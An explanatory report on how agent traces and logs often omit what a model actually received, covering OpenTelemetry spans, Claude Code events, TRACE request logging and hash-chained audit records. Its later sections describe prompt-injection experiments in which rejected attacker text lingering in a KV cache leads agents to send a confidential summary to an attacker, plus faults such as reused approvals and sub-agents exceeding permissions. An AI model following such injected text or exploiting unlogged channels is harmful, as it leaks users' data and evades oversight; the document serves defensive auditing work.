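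The definition of `gen_ai.tool.call.result` also doesn't specify whether the text is recorded before or after a size limit is applied. The instrumentation (the code that produces the spans) will record the full result if it wraps only the tool, but the shortened one if it wraps the harness code that also applies the limit. The field covers only successful calls, so after a failure the span may contain only an error type, even if the model received a long error message.

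OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* page directs readers to a separate repository for them. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post on the blog of the software company TrueFoundry, they moved in release 1.42.0 of the core conventions. As of 21 August 2026, the new repository had the status "Development" and no official release, so the generative AI conventions had no version number of their own. The maintainers could add a field for changed content at any time, though Wang's overview of the repository mentions none.

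A search for `gen_ai.input.messages` can return nothing even when the prompt was recorded. The prompt may be in the trace under an older name, because OpenTelemetry asks instrumentation libraries built for version 1.36.0 or earlier to keep producing the old format unless the user opts in to the new one. It may also be in a separate event, since the current conventions include an optional one that records the chat history independently of the trace.

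### One long result in two spans

Suppose a tool returns the 60,000-character result from the Inspect example, and the harness cuts it to 16,384 characters before the next model call. The operator has turned on content for tool spans but not for model spans. The previous model call used 20,000 input tokens and produced 300 output tokens. The trace then contains the following:

```
execute_tool fetch_report
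    gen_ai.tool.call.id                    call_8
    gen_ai.tool.call.result                [60,000 characters]

chat example-model
    gen_ai.input.messages                  [not recorded]
    gen_ai.usage.input_tokens              24,400
    gen_ai.usage.cache_read.input_tokens   20,000
```

Someone who finds the decisive line in the tool span, followed by a wrong answer, will probably conclude that the model overlooked the line. The only evidence against this is the token count, which allows the same rough check as in Inspect. The complete result would have brought the input to about 20,000 + 300 + 15,000 = 35,300 tokens, but the trace records 24,400, which the shortened result accounts for.

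The harness could also have produced that count by sending the complete result and clearing 10,900 tokens of older results in the same step. But clearing an early result would have prevented the provider from reusing the cached text after it. Since 20,000 tokens were read from the cache, the older history was almost certainly unchanged and the new result was the one cut. A low cache count would have been less informative, because caches also expire.

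The calculation needs a correct total. OpenTelemetry says `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` should include cached tokens, so for some providers the instrumentation has to add several numbers together. If it leaves out the cached tokens, the model's input will look far smaller than it was. Even a correct total can't show which part of the result the harness kept.

If the model span does include its input messages, the reader can look for the tool message with the id `call_8`. It has 16,384 characters, and comparing it with the tool span shows exactly which text the harness removed. What a reader can establish depends on which of the two texts the operator chose to record:

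| Tool result recorded | Input messages recorded | What a reader can establish |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | That both calls took place, and roughly how much text the model had |
| Yes | No | What the tool returned, and roughly how much text the model had |
| No | Yes | What the client sent, but not what the harness had removed |
| Yes | Yes | What the harness removed before sending |

The last row holds only if nothing altered the texts on their way into the trace. It also covers only the client's side, because these spans describe the call as the client made it. If Claude's API cleared content, the spans wouldn't show it, since the general attribute list has no field for `applied_edits`. `gen_ai.system_instructions` is also worth searching, because LiteLLM's summaries may be there.

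Even a complete pair of spans shows only that the text was available to the model. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent records, points out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. If a trace shows that the decisive line was in the model's input, a wrong answer can't be blamed on that line being missing, but the trace still doesn't explain the answer.

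### Traces that hold less than the model saw

OpenTelemetry warns that recorded messages may exceed the backend's limits for a single attribute or for a whole batch of data (the backend is the system that stores the traces). Like the 100-line limit on Inspect's SandboxEvent, these limits shorten the record without changing what the model saw.

Suppose this time the harness sends the complete result, so the model's input has about 141,000 characters: 81,000 of earlier history and 60,000 from the tool. The instrumentation writes the messages to the span as one string, in the order the harness sent them. If the backend keeps only the first 32,000 characters of any value, that span will contain the start of the conversation but none of the new result, which is at the end. The tool span will contain the first 32,000 characters of the result. If the model misses a line later in the result, a reader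 could easily conclude that the model never received it.

Some instrumentation can shorten each message separately and keep the list intact. This is easier to read, but a 2,000-character tool message in the trace could be exactly what the harness gave the model, or the instrumentation could have shortened it to save space in the log. The conventions allow instrumentation to filter and truncate messages but don't define a field to record that it did. A truncation notice from the harness, like the one Codex adds, would suggest that the model got a shortened version. Without a notice, the reader again has to compare token counts.

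Redaction has the same effect. OpenTelemetry lets an application attach a hook, a function that can modify the messages or upload them to external storage. If the hook modifies them, the span should contain the modified version. If a company uses the hook to remove customers' names from its traces, it will look as if the model never received those names.

The externally stored copy may be the better record. Many systems keep only a sample of their traces to save money, but OpenTelemetry recommends calling the hook whether or not a span is in the sample. The hook receives the instructions, inputs and outputs of model calls. The convention doesn't mention the tool span's result, so an operator who relies on the hook alone may have everything the client sent to the model but no copy of what the harness cut from that result.

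### OpenAI's traces

OpenAI has the opposite default. *Tracing*, its guide to traces in the Agents API, says that tracing is on for new sessions. A "generation" span shows the recorded input and output of a model response, and a tool span shows the call and its result "when available". Organisations with export enabled can download the traces in OpenTelemetry's data format.

The guide describes the recorded input as whatever is "associated with that response, such as a user message or a tool result", which may not be the complete context. In its example session, the main agent used 126,390 input tokens over six generations, an average of about 21,000 each. If a generation span shows only a short user message, the model must have received much more than that. But the guide lists token counts only for agents and whole sessions, so a reader can't check the size of a single generation's input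 in the way shown in the example above.

OpenAI stores the results of MCP tool calls in each call's `output` field, and the separate result panel can be empty. A script that reads only the panel would then report that the tool returned nothing.

### Claude Code seen from three places

Claude Code can also send OpenTelemetry events. *Mind the Gap* (Holmwood, 2026), a study published by the security company Origin, compared these events with two other records of the same tool calls. Holmwood ran Claude Code on Windows, captured its network traffic through a local proxy and logged the processes that Windows started. The events and network traffic share an id for each tool call, but the Windows process log doesn't include that id, so he put a unique marker in each command to match all three records.

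| Source | Command | Result text |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | As the model wrote it | Yes, as Claude Code sends it back to the model |
| Claude Code's `tool_result` event | As the model wrote it | No, only its size in bytes |
| Windows process events | As the computer ran it | No |

The `tool_result` event therefore doesn't contain the result, even though Holmwood had turned on every content setting he could find. Tool output is available in Claude Code's tracing spans, a beta feature he didn't test. For the 60,000-character example, the event would include a size, but it is unclear whether Claude Code measures that size before or after shortening a result. This can't be determined from the study, because the command in the event it reproduces wrote to a file and the recorded size was zero.

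The sources also differed on commands. Claude Code wraps the model's command in a longer PowerShell script that neither the event nor the network traffic contains. In one test, the event and the traffic both contained a variable for the computer's name, but Windows ran the command with the actual name. Holmwood concludes that the operating system provides the best evidence of what an agent did. However, Windows doesn't record the text sent to the model, which appears only in the network traffic.

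In another capture, Windows recorded 27 process starts that neither of the other sources could account for. One came from Holmwood's test prompt. Claude Code started the other 26 by itself, including Git commands and a search for other editors on the machine. This could matter for an investigation because, if a harness adds the output of such a command to the prompt, the model will have information that doesn't appear in any tool span.

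In one test, Holmwood gave Claude Code an MCP tool that did nothing and reported success. The event recorded a success, although the file the command should have created didn't exist. Someone who found the file missing might blame the agent for inventing its report, when the agent had only passed on what the tool returned.

These findings come from one agent (versions 2.1.222 to 2.1.228) on one operating system. Holmwood designed the prompts to produce disagreements and didn't study how often they occur in ordinary use. These limits hardly affect the finding about missing result text, since one capture is enough to show which fields an event has. The 27 process starts come from a single run and may not be typical.

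### Half a million GitHub workflow logs

Researchers who study agents in public projects usually can't choose what those projects record. *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects logs from GitHub Agentic Workflows. In this system, developers describe a recurring task in a text file, and GitHub starts a coding agent on a schedule or after an event such as a new issue. The dataset covers 25,014 workflows in 5,051 repositories and includes 4,112,526 run records and 562,877 non-empty log archives.

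The team found the workflows by searching GitHub for a phrase that the system writes at the top of each generated file. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, so they searched one range of file sizes at a time and split any range that reached that limit. They then checked that the phrase was in each file's header. Of 25,227 candidates, 63 failed this check and 150 could no longer be retrieved.

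GitHub deletes run records after 400 days and public logs after at most 90, so the team could look for logs only for the 2,453,263 runs from the last 90 days. About 23% of these runs have a log with content. Many of the others probably never started an agent, so fewer agent logs are missing than this figure suggests. In a check of 2,900 empty archives, 93% showed only skipped jobs. Only 6,040 workflows have any logs, and 59 workflows with one type of trigger supply 13% of the total, so a statistic over all the archives may largely describe a few busy projects.

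An agent's log can contain its visible messages, its tool calls and their responses, and the path and size of the prompt file. The examples that Khelifi and colleagues show don't include the full text of the prompt, and they warn against treating these logs as complete prompts or private reasoning. They don't report how many of the other archives lack the full text. A researcher could recover part of the prompt from the workflow file in the repository version that the run record identifies. The workflow file linked in the dataset may not be the version that ran, because the dataset links to the file as it stood when the team found it. Even the right file would not show what the harness added or removed during the run.

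In one of the published cases, an agent checks a software update by requesting the differences between versions 2.4.1 and 2.5.0, writes that it has all the information it needs, and posts its verdict. The published excerpt omits those differences. If the verdict were wrong, a reader without the model's input could hardly tell whether the agent had reasoned badly or had seen only part of the update.

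Where the model's input is missing, the logs can't answer several questions that researchers might want to put to them:

- whether an agent ignored evidence or never received it
- how often harnesses cut or cleared results, and whether agents made more mistakes afterwards
- whether an agent broke an instruction that was still in its context
- whether several agents that agreed on a finding had seen the same evidence

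The last question also arises in another published case, where an agent sent a documentation change to three reviewing agents. One didn't respond, and the main agent treated the agreement between the other two as support for their findings. The log shows that they agreed, but their agreement would be weaker support if both had received the same shortened text.

The dataset is better suited to questions about visible events, such as how agents respond when a tool refuses a request. In one log, an access policy blocked an agent from reading the issue it was supposed to sort, and the agent reported that it couldn't complete the task. This log is enough to show that the agent wasn't at fault, because the tool's response includes a notice that the policy filtered the content.

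## Recording the request sent at every step: the TRACE framework

A harness can record the inputs that are missing from the GitHub logs by saving every model request before sending it. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents a framework that does this, TRACE (Transparent Research on Agent Contexts and Environments). Hagar built it for controlled experiments on how one part of a harness, such as a stored fact about the user, changes an agent's behaviour. Both these experiments and investigations of wrong answers need the exact text the model had.

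### Where the hooks sit

TRACE runs on Pi, the open-source harness that has also served as the base of OpenClaw. Developers can add extensions to Pi, which are pieces of code that run at fixed points called hooks. Pi's *Extensions* gives their order, and five of them matter most here:

| Hook | When it runs | What a logger can save |
|---|---|---|
| `tool_result` | After a tool has run | The result, which extensions can still redact or replace |
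| `context` | Before a model call | The conversation, without system messages |
| `context_with_system` | Directly after `context` | The complete message list |
| `before_provider_request` | Before Pi sends the request | The request in the provider's own format |
| `provider_stream_event` | While the reply arrives | The provider's events, before Pi converts them |

TRACE's logger is a Pi extension that the agent can't see. It saves the complete context before each model call, the serialized request (the text that goes to the provider), and every tool definition and tool call. For each memory, it records whether the harness selected it, how the harness turned it into text, where that text entered the context, and whether anything changed it later. If a model didn't use a stored fact, a reader can check whether the fact reached the model.

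The request can differ from Pi's own transcript. An extension can force a different system prompt for one run. The provider then receives the forced text, but the transcript still records the ordinary prompt sections, so someone who read only the transcript would judge the model against instructions it did not receive.

The logger should also run last, because extensions run in the order Pi loads them and each receives the previous one's changes. If a privacy filter removes a customer's address after the logger has run, the log will contain an address that the model didn't get. TRACE reduces this risk by preventing Pi from loading whatever extensions it finds on the machine, and by recording which ones each session loaded. According to Pi, the provider hooks run only where the connection to that provider supports them, so it is worth checking that the log has a request for every model call.

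Pi also lets one tool call another. The inner tool's result goes only to the outer tool, but it still passes through the `tool_result` hook, so a logger there can save text that never reached the model. Each inner call carries the id of the outer call, so a reader can separate its result from those the model received.

### One sentence of memory, the same search results

Hagar used TRACE to test whether a memory about the user changes which sources an agent cites. The agents answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, such as which party will win the Senate. For each question, the search tool returned the same ten articles whatever the agent searched for. Nine came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, three from each group, and the tenth promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. A second tool opened saved copies of the articles.

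One of the ten conditions had no memory, and each of the other nine had one short memory, such as "The user identifies as a Republican." TRACE put the memory in a message directly before the question, hidden from the user, and included it in every request. Six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, answered each of five questions ten times in each condition, for a total of 3,000 trials. Every trial with a memory had a matching no-memory trial with the same model, question and article order.

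| Memory | Measure | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes a left-leaning publisher | Publisher among the first three sources | +33.0 points | 28.7 to 37.7 |
| Likes a centrist publisher | Same | +32.7 points | 28.0 to 37.3 |
| Likes a right-leaning publisher | Same | +39.0 points | 34.3 to 43.7 |
| Is a Republican | Partisan balance of the first three sources | +0.125 | 0.081 to 0.166 |
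| Is a Democrat | Same | −0.035 | −0.072 to 0.002 |
| Distrusts mainstream media | Same | +0.123 | 0.085 to 0.161 |
| Distrusts mainstream media | False-claim article cited anywhere | +6.3 points | 2.7 to 10.0 |

The balance score runs from −1 (all left-leaning) to +1 (all right-leaning). A rise of 0.125 is about the same as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A memory that the user keeps a houseplant had no detectable average effect, so the content of the other memories mattered, not just the presence of a memory. Memories that the user is a college professor or a real estate broker also had no significant effect.

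The publisher result is the strongest, holding for every combination of model and publisher except Claude Opus 5.5 with left-leaning publishers, where the rise was too small to distinguish from chance. The result for false claims is weaker and came mainly from Opus 5.5, which cited those articles in 54% of answers with the distrust memory and 24% without it. The OpenAI models never cited them. Citations counted even when the answer criticised the claim. When Hagar reanalysed the three Claude models with a different statistical method, the interval included zero.

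GPT-6 Astra put the right-leaning publisher among its first three sources in 24% of answers without a memory and 78% with one, but the search tool's log would be identical in two matched trials. The pages the model opened might differ, but a list of them wouldn't explain why, and the visible conversation doesn't include the memory. An investigator with only these records would probably attribute the different citations to chance. The saved request contains the memory sentence that distinguishes the two trials.

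Finding the memory in the request doesn't prove that it caused a particular citation. If Astra cites Fox News on the Senate question, it might have done so without the memory. But we can use the two rates to estimate the memory's effect over many answers. Without the memory, about 24 answers in 100 would have cited the preferred publisher. With it, 78 did, so the memory accounts for at least 54 of those 78, or 69%.

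Hagar turned compaction off and allowed at most eight model calls per trial, so the experiment doesn't test TRACE on long runs. TRACE also can't record what happens inside a commercial harness such as Claude Code. The nearest substitute there is a network proxy like Holmwood's.

### What it costs to keep every request

Each request repeats the history before it. If every step adds *d* tokens, the first request has *d* tokens, the second 2*d*, and the last of *n* requests has *nd*. Saving them all in full therefore takes

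*d* + 2*d* + … + *nd* = *d* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens.

With 2,000 new tokens per step and 200 steps, this comes to 40.2 million tokens. The run contains only 2,000 × 200 = 400,000 tokens of distinct text, so the log stores each token about 100 times on average. In an eight-call trial like Hagar's, the average is only 4.5 times, and saving complete requests is practical.

A log of a longer run can store each piece of text once, under its hash, and save each request as a list of references to those pieces. If every step adds one piece, 200 requests need 20,100 references, which take up about 0.6 MB at 32 bytes each. The text takes up 1.6 MB at four bytes per token, so the total is about 2.2 MB, compared with 161 MB for complete requests. A system prompt and tool definitions of 10,000 tokens would add 2 million tokens to the complete requests but only 10,000 to the log with references.

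Inspect already stores repeated messages once. The method also prevents errors like the one in Inspect's older logs, where a later edit could change an earlier recorded input. If the log never overwrites a piece, an edited message gets a new hash and the old request still refers to the old text. A reader can then find changes by comparing the lists. If the reference for result 5 differs between requests 30 and 31, the result changed between the two calls, although the lists don't show what changed it or why.

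These figures are for text. Screenshots are much larger, and a harness can't recapture an old one once the screen has changed. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that archiving full screenshots over a thousand state transfers takes hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes.

Logging complete requests also creates a privacy risk, because a request can contain the user's files, messages and political views, including text that the user never sees. In Hagar's format, the sentence about being a Republican appears in every request of the trial, so deleting it from a log of complete requests means finding every copy, while a log with references has only one. But if the log keeps the sentence's ordinary hash, anyone who can read the log can hash a few likely sentences and see which one matches. Shah and Kathrotia suggest using keyed hashes for fixed identifiers and keeping the full text in an access-controlled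 or encrypted store. An outsider can't check guesses against a keyed hash without the key. The logger needs protection too, because a Pi extension can read credentials as well as prompts.

### What a saved request leaves out

A saved request doesn't show edits the provider makes after receiving it, such as server-side clearing and compaction. The provider may report these edits in its reply. A Pi extension attached to `provider_stream_event` could save Anthropic's `applied_edits` list.

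The request also differs slightly from what the model processes. A chat template turns the request's list of messages into one sequence of tokens, with markers that separate the speakers and turns. For an open-weight model, an investigator can run the template and recover the exact tokens, as long as the log identifies the template's version. With a commercial API, the provider applies the template. If the provider changes it, the same request could produce a different input, and the client's log wouldn't show the change.

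The server may also hold text from earlier in the session that is in neither the request nor the transcript. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested whether such text can change what an agent does.

### Deleted text that stays in the cache

When a model processes a token, it computes vectors called keys and values, which it uses again for every later token. Storing them in a KV cache saves the server from reprocessing the whole conversation at each step. This is usually harmless because vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, compare each request with their cached text and reuse only the part that matches. But an application can instead keep one cache per session and add only the tokens of each new turn. If it then deletes a rejected part of the conversation from the transcript, that part may remain in the cache.

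Zhang and Yang gave an agent a confidential revenue summary to deliver and named "finance-desk" as the approved recipient. The agent then received text that named another recipient, "red-canary", which stood for an attacker. The application rejected this text, removed it from the transcript and asked the agent to choose a recipient and deliver the summary. In one version of the test, the researchers kept using the old cache, and in the other they rebuilt it from the cleaned transcript. The model received identical tokens at the final step in both versions.

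They tested seven open-weight models with three sources for the rejected text (a retrieved document, a tool result and a user message) and three strengths of wording, 63 cases in all. The agent sent the summary to the attacker in 25 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. The word "red-canary" was absent from the final request in all 63 cases.

Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B each failed in all nine of their cases, Granite-3.3-8B in six and Qwen2.5-14B in one. The other three models, including the largest, Seed-OSS-36B, never failed. Agents sent the summary to the attacker in 10 of 21 cases when the rejected text claimed to override earlier instructions, and in 7 of 21 when it only stated a recipient, without giving a command.

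Two checks support the explanation that the cached text caused the failures. When the researchers left the rejected text in the visible prompt, the same 25 cases failed, so the text had the same effect whether it was in the prompt or only in the cache. When they replaced the attacker's name in the rejected text with neutral tokens and kept the cache exactly the same length, none of the 25 failed.

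This problem can also occur when an application uses a proper rollback function. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, can return a conversation to an earlier saved state. Zhang and Yang used it with five of the models and confirmed that the attacker's name was in the saved state before the rollback and gone afterwards. The agent still sent the summary to the attacker in 25 of 45 cases, because LangGraph restores the messages but doesn't guarantee the state of the cache. A warning in the prompt doesn't solve the problem either, because nothing in the cache marks which text the application has rejected. When the researchers repeated their main test on the same five models with an added instruction to ignore rejected content, failures fell from 25 of 45 cases to 14, but GLM-4-9B still failed every time.

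When the researchers replayed the cleaned conversation from the beginning, the agent chose the right recipient in all 63 cases. An investigator who got this result after a real incident would probably conclude that the model had made a random mistake, but randomness played no part in these tests because the model always chose the most likely next token.

The researchers designed every case to provoke the failure and used models with 3.8 to 36 billion parameters, so the figure of 25 in 63 doesn't indicate how often the failure happens in practice. Zhang and Yang list the caches of the large commercial services as "UNKNOWN", so it is unclear whether those services are vulnerable. The risk depends on how the application manages its sessions. If every request carries the full history and the server reuses only matching text, deleted text can't return through the cache.

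Some systems deliberately pass cached state between models. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) describes agents that send another model a short visible message together with their full KV cache. A log of the message would contain only a small part of what the second model received.

Developers who run their own models can check for leftover text by logging the length of the cache. If the transcript is 150 tokens long before the final turn and the cache holds 190, the extra 40 don't belong there. A hash of the tokens used to build the cache is safer because it also reveals a substitution of the same length. Rebuilding the cache after every rejected branch removes the problem and takes little time for a short conversation, about 28 milliseconds for 960 tokens by the formula that Zhang and Yang fitted to one serving engine. Users of a commercial API usually can't inspect the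 cache, so Shah and Kathrotia propose flagging in the log that the server's cache state was hidden, so that a later reader doesn't mistake the saved request for a complete record.

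## Recording each change to the context: the state-transfer audit experiment

Saved requests can show that a tool result changed, but not what changed it or where the missing text went. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness log this information whenever it moves content. In their test, these logs identified the faulty step in 118 of 120 runs, although the researchers also built the harness, chose the faults and set up the other logs used for comparison.

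### What the harness writes down

Shah and Kathrotia divide an agent's data into four stores: the context, the session history, the environment the agent acts on, and the memory that persists between runs. They call any movement of content between these stores, or to another agent, a state transfer. There are eight kinds:

| Transfer | What happens | Main content of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A tool result or web page enters the context | Source, trust label, hash, tool call |
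| Context assembly | The harness loads rule files, tool definitions and memories | A hash of each |
| Compaction | A summary or placeholder replaces older turns | Identifiers and user constraints kept or dropped; pointer to the full transcript |
| Memory write | Content from a run enters memory | Hashes and labels of the source text |
| Consolidation | The harness merges memories | Source entries, and entries it replaced |
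| Action | The agent changes its environment | Tool, arguments, approval |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Snapshot and cache identifiers |
| Delegation | A sub-agent gets a task | Task, permissions, returned result |

All eight share one record format, with identifiers and hashes for the input and output content. The output of one record can be the input of a later one, so a reader can trace content backwards. Suppose an agent takes a prohibited action because of an instruction in its memory. A reader can trace the action's record to the memory entry, and the entry's record to an earlier session, where the observation record identifies the web page that contained the instruction.

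The harness writes these records because the model's account of its input may be wrong. The agent must not be able to change the log, so the harness keeps it in a separate store.

### Hashes and chains

The hash function SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a fixed-size value, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. A log can therefore identify a 60,000-character result by its 64-character hash. Anyone who has the text can check that it's the right one, but the hash alone isn't enough to recover the text.

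Chaining protects the log entries themselves. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents, computes the hash of row *n* from the previous row's hash, the row number and the row's contents:

*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, contents of row *n*)

If someone edits row 17, its hash will no longer match the one stored in row 18, and anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. A person with full access to the log could also recompute every later hash, so an operator needs to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere that person can't change.

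In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions to measure what a hash chain misses. The chain exposed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed those at the last event, because no later entry holds that event's hash. This gap matters because an agent's last action before a failure is often the disputed one. They closed it by also sealing the events in batches of 100. They could detect a second, internally consistent version of the log only by comparing it with hashes published elsewhere.

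### The test on 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia wrote a Python layer that records all eight transfers and tested it on 240 multi-step runs. Half of these were benign. They included approved privileged actions, compactions and clean rollbacks, so a checker couldn't succeed by flagging every unusual event. The other 120 runs had deliberate faults, 20 from each of six families:

- a tool result contains hidden instructions and a false claim about its source
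- compaction drops a constraint set by the user
- a memory merge keeps a claim but drops the limits that its source placed on its use
- the agent reuses an old approval after a rollback
- a rollback leaves deleted text in the server's cache
- a sub-agent exceeds its permissions or passes on untrusted content

The table gives the results, with run counts calculated from the published percentages:

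| Log | Faulty runs flagged | Benign runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 23.3% (28) | 35.0% (42) | 10.8% (13) |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% (20) | 0% | 16.7% (20) |
| Transfer records, checks without a model | 91.7% (110) | 0% | 91.7% (110) |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% (118) | 0% | 98.3% (118) |

The checks that don't use a model compare hashes, identifiers and permissions. They missed ten faults, all compactions that dropped a constraint but kept every identifier. String matching can't detect this kind of loss. The full version adds a model that checks whether each constraint is still in the summary, and it caught eight of the ten.

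The researchers then removed groups of fields from the full records to see how often they could still identify the faulty step:

| Fields removed | Faulty step identified | Runs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, hashes and labels of inputs and outputs | 48.3% | 60 |
| Approvals and cache identifiers | 65.0% | 40 |
| Comparisons of text before and after a rewrite | 83.3% | 18 |

Writing the records takes very little time. Across 20,000 calls, the median was between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds for seven of the transfers and 81.6 microseconds for compaction, where the harness also compares identifiers. The records averaged 524 bytes, so a thousand take up about half a megabyte, not counting the stored text. The times exclude the constraint check, which adds a model call at each compaction. The cost of that check and its accuracy on real failures are unknown.

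### How far the result carries

The runs lost in the three removal tests add up to 60 + 40 + 18 = 118, the same as the number of steps the full records identified. We would expect this if each fault family depended on one group of fields: three families on the input and output fields, two on approvals and cache identifiers, and one, compaction, on the comparisons. Compaction would account for 18 runs instead of 20 because the full records had already missed two. If so, the size of each loss mostly reflects how many fault families the researchers created for that group. With four families about approvals instead of two, removing the approval fields would have looked far more damaging.

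The score is high for a similar reason. Shah and Kathrotia listed known failures, designed a field to expose each one, and then injected those same failures. The test shows that the software records what they designed it to record, and that the records are enough to trace such a fault to its source. It doesn't measure how many faults in ordinary use would fit one of the six families. Shah and Kathrotia say that live models in production still need testing.

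The result for OpenTelemetry-style spans needs even more caution. The checker flagged 35.0% of benign runs and 23.3% of faulty ones, which is worse than chance and suggests a problem with the rule rather than the log. Shah and Kathrotia explain that the spans have no lasting record of approvals, so the checker flagged privileged actions that a user had approved. A rule that ignored approvals would have raised fewer false alarms on the same spans. Shah and Kathrotia say the spans contain timestamps, component roles and tool-call identifiers, but don't mention the optional message text. A trace with both the tool results and the model's inputs might have exposed some of the dropped constraints.

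The experiment produced no false alarms, which is encouraging, but it included only 120 benign runs. Even if those runs were typical, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2.5%.

Only three of the six families change the text available to the model in a way relevant here. Compaction drops a constraint, a memory merge drops the limits on a claim, and an incomplete rollback leaves text in the cache that is missing from the request. In the injection runs, the harness passes on hostile text unchanged. Approval reuse and most of the sub-agent family concern permissions.

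None of the families covers plain truncation. The published format may not reveal it either, because the observation record requires only one hash for each piece of text entering the context. If the harness computes that hash after cutting a result to 16 KiB, the record won't show that a longer version existed. If it hashes the result both before and after the cut, the two hashes will differ, but a reader still won't know which part is missing. The format allows extra details about each transfer, so a harness could add this information.

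### A record for the 60,000-character result

The record below combines the hashes and pointers from Shah and Kathrotia's format with details about truncation that their format doesn't require. It is not an existing standard, and its values are invented. In this example, the tool returned 60,000 bytes at step 8, and the harness kept the first 8,192 bytes and the last 8,192.

```json
{
  "sequence": 17,
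  "previous_record": "b41d...",
  "tool_call": "call_8",
  "raw": {"sha256": "7fe0...", "bytes": 60000, "stored_at": "results/7fe0..."},
  "method": {"name": "keep_start_and_end", "version": "2.3.1",
             "start_bytes": 8192, "end_bytes": 8192},
  "kept": [[0, 8192], [51808, 60000]],
  "marker": "\n[43616 bytes removed]\n",
  "output": {"sha256": "c25a...", "bytes": 16407}
}
```

The output is 23 bytes longer than the kept text because it includes the marker. Each range starts at its first number and ends just before its second, which avoids the ambiguity in Inspect's "from, to" pair.

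The pointer needs the hash beside it because a stored file can change. In Google's road-traffic example, a second query overwrote the rows saved from the first, and a pointer alone would have led an investigator to the wrong data. *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (2026) describes a system that replaces some content with pointers and checks the stored object's identity, version and checksum before restoring it. If the checks are inconclusive, the system keeps the original content in the request.

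The record also has to be linked to the requests that carried the shortened text. These come later, and the harness can't add them to an entry that it has already chained. It can instead write an entry for every request, listing the hashes of the texts inside. If the agent masks results outside a window of ten turns, as in the SWE-agent study, the log continues as follows:

| Entry | Text for `call_8` |
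|---|---|
| Requests at steps 9 to 18 | `c25a...`, the shortened result |
| Change before step 19 | Input `c25a...`, method "mask after 10 turns", output `03bf...` |
| Requests at steps 19 and 20 | `03bf...`, the placeholder |

Suppose the agent gives a wrong answer at step 20. If the decisive line starts at byte 30,000, it falls in the removed range, and no request included it as part of this result. If it starts at byte 5,000, it was in the model's context for ten steps and dropped out two requests before the answer, unless the model had copied it into its own messages.

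Logging each change separately matters because one tool result can be changed several times. *Metis* (2026) describes a harness with six increasingly strong measures to shrink the context: removing images, shortening results, saving them to disk, collapsing the middle of the history, compacting all of it, and applying a final size limit. If each entry records the previous entry's output as its input, a reader can tell which measure removed a given line.

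### Checking a cut by repeating it

A cut like this is deterministic, meaning that the same text and settings always produce the same output. Anyone with the raw result can verify the record in four steps:

1. Fetch the raw result, hash it and compare the hash with `7fe0...`.
2. Run version 2.3.1 of the cutting function with the recorded settings.
3. Hash the output and compare it with `c25a...`.
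4. Find the same text in the saved request for the step in question.

If the first comparison fails, the stored copy has changed or the pointer is wrong. If only step 3 fails, the record may be false, but a missing setting is more likely. When a harness measures its limit in tokens, as Codex now does, the result also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the record needs the tokenizer's version. Converting line endings before hashing can cause a mismatch, because a Windows line ending has one byte more than a Unix one. Two programs can also cause a mismatch by writing the same structured data with its fields in a different order. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by storing each event in a binary format with fixed rules for ordering fields and writing numbers.

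An investigator can do the check without the cutting function by copying the two kept ranges from the raw result, putting the marker between them and hashing the combined text. This works even years later, when nobody can run version 2.3.1 any more. The method and settings are still useful for understanding why the harness kept those ranges.

The harness described in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) would suit this check well because it keeps the complete conversation in memory and mechanically shortens only the tool results shown to the model. Claude's API can clear tool results based on prompt size, which is also mechanical, but the record would have to include the prompt's size at the time and the list of excluded tools.

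A company may have to delete the raw result for privacy reasons. The chain in *aiAuthZ* can still be verified after the deletion, because the row hashes cover a fingerprint of the content, not the content itself. A transformation record could work the same way. It would still show that the harness removed bytes 8,192 to 51,807, but nobody could check whether those bytes included the decisive line.

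### Why a summary has to be stored

Running a summariser again is not a reliable check, even if the log has the exact input, prompt and settings. Setting a model's "temperature" to zero should reduce randomness by making it choose the most likely token every time. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, when given the same prompts repeatedly at this setting, GPT-4o-mini still gave different outputs about a quarter of the time and Llama 3.1 8B less than a tenth of the time.

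A common cause is that servers process several users' requests together in a batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the batch's size can change how the server performs its calculations and slightly alter the model's scores for possible tokens. When two tokens have almost the same score, this can change which one scores higher. If the model then picks a different token, everything it writes afterwards builds on that token. A summary of several hundred words has many points where this can happen.

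Some models don't let developers control the temperature. According to DeepSeek's documentation, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), setting a temperature for its reasoning model has no effect. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), however, describes specially written server code that gives identical output every time. A developer who runs such a server could verify a summary by generating it again, as long as the same model and code were still available.

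For everyone else, the record has to point to a stored copy of the summary. A hash alone would let an investigator verify a copy they already had, but not recover a lost one. The list of kept ranges doesn't apply, because a summary is new text. The record should instead include the summary prompt, the model's name and version, the settings, and a pointer to the history that the model summarised. An investigator can then compare the summary with that history to see what the model left out.

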